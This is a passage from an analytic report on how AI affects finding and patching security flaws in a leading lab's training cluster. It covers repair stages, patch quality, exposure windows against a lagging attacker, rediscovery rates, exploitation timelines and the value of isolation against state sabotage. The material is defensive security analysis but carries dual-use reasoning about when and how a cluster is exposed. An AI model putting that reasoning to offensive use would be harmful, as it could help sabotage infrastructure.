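The leader can also accept a lower standard for a private patch than maintainers can for a public one. Its cluster runs a few known programs, so a patch is acceptable even if it breaks features those programs don't use. The best agent in the PatchBench study blocked every known form of the attack in 82% of tasks and properly repaired the flaw in 59%. AI-written patches may therefore become useful as quick mitigations on a training cluster well before maintainers can accept them without review.

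### Which stages AI shortens

The hypothetical repair at the start of this report took 70 days. AI can already help with every stage, but some of the longest stages depend mainly on other organisations or on physical work.

| Stage | Days | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 4 | Build an exploit and run it | Reproducing flaws that need special hardware |
| Reporting | 2 | Write the report and suggest a patch | Waiting for the maker to read it |
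| Writing | 14 | Draft a patch, often within an hour | Expert review; closed firmware that only the vendor can change |
| Releasing | 20 | Find versions that still lack the fix | Approval by the vendor and server maker |
| Testing | 7 | Write tests and run them on spare servers | Tests on the whole cluster, and faults that take days to appear |
| Installing | 21 | Plan and monitor the update | Draining, restarts and power cycles |
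| Verifying | 2 | Compare versions on every server | Servers that are switched off or in repair |

AI may help more with releases than the table suggests. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for security fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to a released version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says this used to be very hard and is now very easy. Such a search could have shown distributors in April that several Linux series still lacked the fix for Copy Fail. Somebody would still have had to adapt the fix to each series and release it.

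There seems to be little published evidence on AI agents that install updates across large live systems. CodeMender and similar tools only propose code changes. The closest evidence comes from the contest final, where teams could not intervene once their systems were running. At least three of the seven systems had severe stability problems. Two probably failed when one program needed about a terabyte of disk space, and another stopped after its central scheduler ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to stability.

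Those failures came largely from the ordinary software around the models, and teams have had more than a year to improve it. But an agent that updates a training cluster would also depend on such software, and a failure could stop the training run. The leader might start by letting an agent update only spare servers, where a mistake would do much less damage.

### Whether better AI means proportionally faster repair

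Suppose AI speeds up confirming, writing and half of the testing, which together take 21.5 of the 70 days. If it does this work ten times as fast, the repair takes

48.5 + 21.5 / 10 ≈ 51 days

An AI a hundred times as fast would reduce this only to about 49 days, so a large lead in AI would do very little to shorten the time to repair a flaw in a vendor's product.

The leader can fix its own training code without an outside vendor. Confirming the flaw and writing and testing a fix would take 25 days, followed by a restart of the job. The tenfold speed-up would reduce those 25 days to less than six. Better AI therefore helps most where the leader controls every stage, which is a reason to replace closed components with ones it can repair itself.

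The quality of patches matters as well as speed, since a wrong one has to go through the stages again. Two of the studies compared older and newer models under the same conditions:

| Study | Models | Stopped the known attack | Correct by the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 → Opus 4.7 | 78% → 90% | 44% → 61% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% → 98% | 42% → 58% |
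| Shen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.8 | 86% → 93% | 38% → 48% |
| Shen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro → 3.5 Flash | 58% → 78% | 32% → 44% |

The newer models wrote more correct patches in every comparison, but the share that failed the stricter tests fell by only 16–30%. Le and colleagues may have counted some secure patches as failures, because their tests also required the behaviour the original developers had chosen.

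AI that could review patches as reliably as an expert would make a bigger difference, because it would shorten the wait for human review. That wait now delays far more patches than writing them does. 1Password reports that Anthropic, when asked about the study, recommended checking patches by running them and having experts do the final review for now.

To find out whether better AI speeds up repair in proportion, researchers would need dates for each stage, from discovery to the last patched server, at operators with different AI models. They would also need to count patches later withdrawn or bypassed. The leader could start with its own records, comparing similar flaws repaired before and after it adopted a new model.

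## Whether a trailing attacker can use flaws the leader already knows

Taking 70 days to fix a flaw does no harm if nobody else learns of it in that time. The leader's advantage from finding a flaw first therefore depends on how long a rival with weaker AI takes to learn of it.

### The exposure window

The case for worrying about such a rival has three steps:

1. The leader finds a flaw in its own cluster and starts to repair it.
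2. The trailing attacker finds the same flaw later, or learns of it from someone else.
3. The cluster is exposed if the attacker can reach the flaw before the leader has installed the fix everywhere.

If both times run from the day the leader finds the flaw,

exposure window = time to fix − time for the attacker to learn of the flaw

An attacker can use the flaw only if they learn of it before the repair ends. If the repair takes 70 days, an attacker who learns of the flaw on day 50 has 20 days to use it, and one who learns of it on day 90 has none.

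Before a patch is released, an attacker with weaker AI is at a disadvantage because it has to find the flaw unaided. Once the patch is public, the attacker only has to build an exploit from it before the operator installs it. An attacker who stole the leader's list of unfixed flaws could skip the search, so the leader should guard that list about as carefully as its models.

### While the flaw is secret

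The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind the frontier in capability. That is down from an estimated six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

On AISI's 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, scored about the same as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

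The table assumes that the attacker finds the flaw as soon as its AI reaches the level the leader's AI had when it found the flaw, and that no patch becomes public before the leader has finished. Four months is about 122 days and seven months about 213. The 140 days for firmware is the 20-week median that Meta's engineers reported for serious bugs in vendors' network cards.

| Repair | Time to fix | Window, four-month lag | Window, seven-month lag |
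|---|---|---|---|
| The 70-day example | 70 days | None | None |
| Network card firmware | 140 days | 18 days | None |
| The same firmware, installed when a run ends 60 days later | 200 days | 78 days | None |

A four-month lead is therefore long enough for an ordinary repair but not for a slow one, while a seven-month lead is long enough for all three.

The leader's real lead could be longer than AISI estimates, because AISI compares public release dates and the leader can search its cluster for flaws with a model it has not released. It could also be shorter, because a state may have unreleased models too or get access to a closed model, and because AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open models can do. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

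The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tracked the same gap since early 2025. Its tests show Chinese models improving but consistently behind American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google has documented Chinese, North Korean and Russian state hackers using AI to look for flaws.

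### How often others find the same flaw

The table treats capability as a threshold below which the attacker finds nothing. In practice, a weaker searcher sometimes finds a flaw early while a stronger searcher misses it. Studies of rediscovery measure how often different people find the same flaw.

In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days. CyberScoop reported that others had found and disclosed 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. These figures exclude rediscoveries that stayed secret, because Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* counts only flaws that others both discover and disclose. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the collection was small and may not be typical.

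*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often more than one party reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. The flaws in this study were probably easier to find than those in RAND's, because the owners of RAND's flaws had an interest in collecting ones that would stay secret.

AI seems to have raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that maybe a third of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. Many of the people reporting flaws probably use similar public models, which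 tend to find the same mistakes. Others should be much less likely to rediscover a flaw that only the leader's unreleased model can find.

Even a low rate matters when there are many flaws. If the leader had 100 unfixed flaws, RAND's 90-day rate would give this chance that somebody else found at least one of them within 90 days, assuming the discoveries were independent:

1 − 0.9913¹⁰⁰ ≈ 58%

That person would more likely be a researcher than a saboteur. But if a researcher reports the flaw, a public patch will reveal it sooner.

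Tests of weaker models give more direct evidence about a trailing attacker. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that an AI tool from the security company AISLE had found. The models received the files that contained the flaws but no description of what was wrong. The best model found 65 of the 95 (68%) in four attempts.

The results depended strongly on the programming language. A typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, the language that matters more for a training cluster. The best model for C found 62%. An attacker can partly make up for weak models by combining several of them. Twelve attempts spread over three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts with the strongest model found 65 for $128.

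The study probably makes rediscovery look too easy, because the models knew which files to read. An attacker searching the kernel would have tens of thousands of files to choose from. The models also reported three to four separate findings for every flaw they rediscovered, and someone would have to sort through those. AISLE employees wrote the study.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports much lower rates for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Three models, again given the right file, found the intended flaw in six of 54 attempts. Five of those successes were by GPT-5.5. No model found the flaw in the Linux kernel.

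The other two models were about a year old. One was Kimi K2. The paper calls the other Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Together they succeeded in one of 36 attempts, which suggests that a year's lag seriously handicaps an attacker working on difficult flaws in C. But six flaws are too few to give a reliable success rate, and these models had a small budget for each attempt.

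The models often missed the intended flaw because they settled on other suspicious code in the same file. Some of that code could contain a real flaw, and an attacker can use any real flaw, including one the leader has never seen.

Rediscovery rates therefore also help to estimate how many flaws the leader has missed. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains a method for counting frogs in a pond, which compares how many turn up in both of two separate catches. Suppose that the leader finds 41 flaws, the rival finds 62, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is

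41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

In this case, the leader knows only 6 of the rival's 62 flaws, and faster repair won't help with the other 56. If 31 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 82 and the leader would know half of the rival's flaws. When both sides often find the same flaws, fast repair is more urgent, but the leader's search also covers more of what the rival can find. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws first.

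### After a patch is public

In the 70-day example, the maker releases the patch on day 40, and testing, installing and verifying take another 30 days. Suppose that the attacker needs four days to study the patch and build an exploit. The window is then

30 − 4 = 26 days

This repair finishes well within a four-month capability lag, but it leaves the cluster exposed for almost four weeks. If weaker AI made the attacker take twice as long to develop the exploit, the window would shrink only to 22 days. An emergency train that finished within three days would close it.

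For open-source software, the attacker can start earlier, when the fix appears in the project's public code. If that happened on day 20, the window would be 46 days. Copy Fail's fix was public for 33 days before Red Hat released a patched kernel.

Attackers can realistically start exploiting a flaw they want within four days of its disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software found by an AI agent. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more within seven. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase to rapid use of known flaws rather than a surge in zero-days, and think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search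 for new flaws.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident response company Mandiant, estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw fell to minus seven days in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier figures as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

Mandiant counts from the release of the patch to the first known attack, so a flaw that attackers used before the patch has a negative time. Suppose there are four flaws. Attackers used one of them 45 days before its patch and the others 3, 5 and 9 days afterwards. The average is

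(−45 + 3 + 5 + 9) / 4 = −7 days

Attackers used three of these four flaws only after the patch, so an average of minus seven days does not mean that a typical attack starts a week before the patch. The real average also includes many zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample before a patch existed. The average leaves out every flaw that nobody exploited. First attacks often go unnoticed or unpublished, as an earlier analysis on Google Cloud pointed out, so the true times may be shorter.

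Other organisations measure different things and get very different results. For newly disclosed serious flaws, Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days until the US agency CISA listed them as exploited. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2026 as 80 days from a flaw's publication to its entry in the company's own catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 120 days in 2025. VulnCheck also counts old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use, which probably explains much of the difference.

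VulnCheck found that 23% of the flaws it added in that period were attacked on or before the day they were published, compared with 29% in 2025. Attackers had not yet used most of them when they became public, so a quick operator had a chance to patch first. For flaws the leader already knows, this figure is more relevant than Mandiant's average, which partly reflects flaws that attackers found before any defender did.

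### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers use a small share of all flaws. Poireault reports that VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. Attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to Project Glasswing. Rapid7 gives a share of 0.8% for 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

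These figures count only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. They also understate the eventual share, because many of the flaws are new and attackers may still use them. At 1.3%, attackers would use about 58 of the roughly 4,460 reported flaws that had no patch in Anthropic's November count.

The 1.3% share is a poor estimate of the risk from a state that targets one cluster, because most recorded attacks are on systems that thousands of organisations expose to the internet. Website management software accounted for a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in early 2026, and operating systems for less than a tenth. The low share is reassuring for a company that attackers have no particular interest in, and it helps an operator decide which flaws ordinary criminals are likely to use.

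### Whether slow repair cancels the head start

Finding flaws faster could make the leader less safe if patches come out faster than it can install them. When the leader reports a flaw, the report leads to a public patch, and the patch reveals the flaw to an attacker that could not have found it. The attacker can then exploit the flaw until the leader installs the patch.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI will let attackers build exploits earlier, so ordinary companies will have to repair flaws faster than today's best defenders do. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

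But they exempt the largest technology companies, which they think could soon use AI agents to search their software for flaws and patch it before anyone runs it. The leader has comparable money and staff. However, it depends on vendors for firmware and may not want to interrupt a training run, so parts of its cluster could still take as long to repair as an ordinary company's systems.

The leader can avoid much of this problem by patching its own cluster before it reports a flaw. Suppose it takes one day each to confirm a kernel flaw, write a private patch, test it and install it, and the leader then reports the flaw on day 4. When the public patch comes out, the leader's cluster is already patched, and other operators have waited only four extra days. If the private repair took 48 days, the delay would be much harder to justify, and somebody else might report the flaw first. The leader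 usually can't patch closed firmware itself.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe make a more general argument for the defender in a 2019 paper, which Murphy and Stone summarise. When attacker and defender both invest more, the extra effort favours the attacker at low levels of investment, because the defender has probably missed whatever flaw the attacker finds. At high levels it favours the defender, because a system that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws and the defender can find nearly all of them. According to Poireault, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks frontier AI currently helps defenders more than attackers.

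Real clusters do change. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the number of undiscovered flaws like this:

change in undiscovered flaws = flaws introduced − flaws discovered − flaws removed in other ways

In the model, the number of flaws discovered each month is proportional to the number still undiscovered. Suppose that new software adds 20 flaws a month and an ordinary search finds 5% of the undiscovered flaws each month. If nothing else removes flaws, the number of undiscovered flaws settles at 400, because 5% of 400 is 20. An AI that searches ten times as fast finds 50% a month, so the number settles at 40.

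A rival that finds 5% a month would then discover two flaws a month that the leader doesn't know about, instead of 20. But the leader still has to repair 20 flaws a month for as long as new software keeps arriving, so better discovery does not reduce its repair work in the long run.

If the leader adds no new software, the flaws eventually run out. This is a good reason to find and fix flaws before a run and then change as little as possible. The approach works only if nearly all the flaws are found before the run starts, since every patch during the run may add new ones.

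### What an attacker needs besides a flaw

Besides a flaw to exploit, a saboteur needs a way into the cluster. Most of the kernel flaws of 2026 required an account or some other means of running code on a server. AISI's simulated attacks start with access to the network, so its estimate of the lag provides little evidence about how well weaker AI could get in. Attackers may also get in without using a software flaw. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers first got in through an exploit in 32% of cases and through deceptive phone calls in 11%.

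The attacker must also understand the system. Anyone can study the Linux kernel, but the leader's training code, network layout and software versions are private. An attacker who doesn't know these details may do little more than crash a few servers and reveal the intrusion.

Finally, the damage has to outlast a restart. The Llama 3 run recovered quickly from hundreds of stops, so crashing a server causes little delay. To delay the leader by weeks, the attacker would have to corrupt the run without anyone noticing for weeks, or crash it and destroy the checkpoints. Ransomware groups already destroy backups so that victims cannot recover. Kutscher advises companies to keep backups separate from their ordinary accounts, in storage that nobody can alter. Storing checkpoints that way would limit the damage a saboteur could do through any flaw.

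### Isolation against a patient state

Some defenders conclude that isolation and monitoring matter more than any single patch. Kutscher recommends the strictest limits on who can reach management systems, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and keeping logs for longer than the usual 90 days. These measures also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Monitoring often fails against the attackers who matter most here. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed, more than twice the 54 days covered by the Llama 3 record. Many hid in network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, and most BMCs and network cards probably can't run it either.

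The opposing view is that a patient state needs only one unfixed flaw to break in. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* describes an older form of this argument, in which the defender must work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent even one break-in. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a related view in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because the standoff they describe works only if states can expect to disable a rival's AI project.

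A state can't always be patient, though. A secret flaw loses its value when someone else finds it, and IT Brief UK argues that AI makes this more likely and so pushes attackers to act sooner. The training run also ends after a few months. One flaw may not be enough either, since some well-known attacks, such as Stuxnet, needed several.

An invented example shows when isolation matters more than patching. Suppose that the attacker has a 30% chance of getting into the cluster during a run. Once inside, the attacker has a 15% chance of doing lasting damage through each unfixed flaw, independently of the others. With *n* unfixed flaws,

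chance of success = 0.3 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)

The last column shows what happens if better isolation halves the chance of getting in.

| Unfixed flaws | 30% chance of getting in | 15% chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 14% |
| 10 | 24% | 12% |
| 5 | 17% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |

Fixing half of 20 flaws lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 29% to 24%, while isolation that halves the chance of getting in lowers it to 14%. Patching helps much more when few flaws remain, and going from five flaws to two halves the risk. A leader with a long list of unfixed flaws should therefore start with isolation, unless it can fix nearly all of them. The example assumes that isolation works equally well against every flaw, but a flaw in the isolation itself, such as one in a network switch, would need fixing first.

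A state that only wants to slow a rival might attempt sabotage even with a 17% chance of success, especially if the rival could not prove who was responsible. Deterrence requires a higher chance of success, because a leader that expects sabotage to fail five times out of six may go ahead with its project anyway. The harder a cluster is to sabotage by cyberattack, the more the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose depends on physical attack, which is the danger *Against racing to AGI* warns about.
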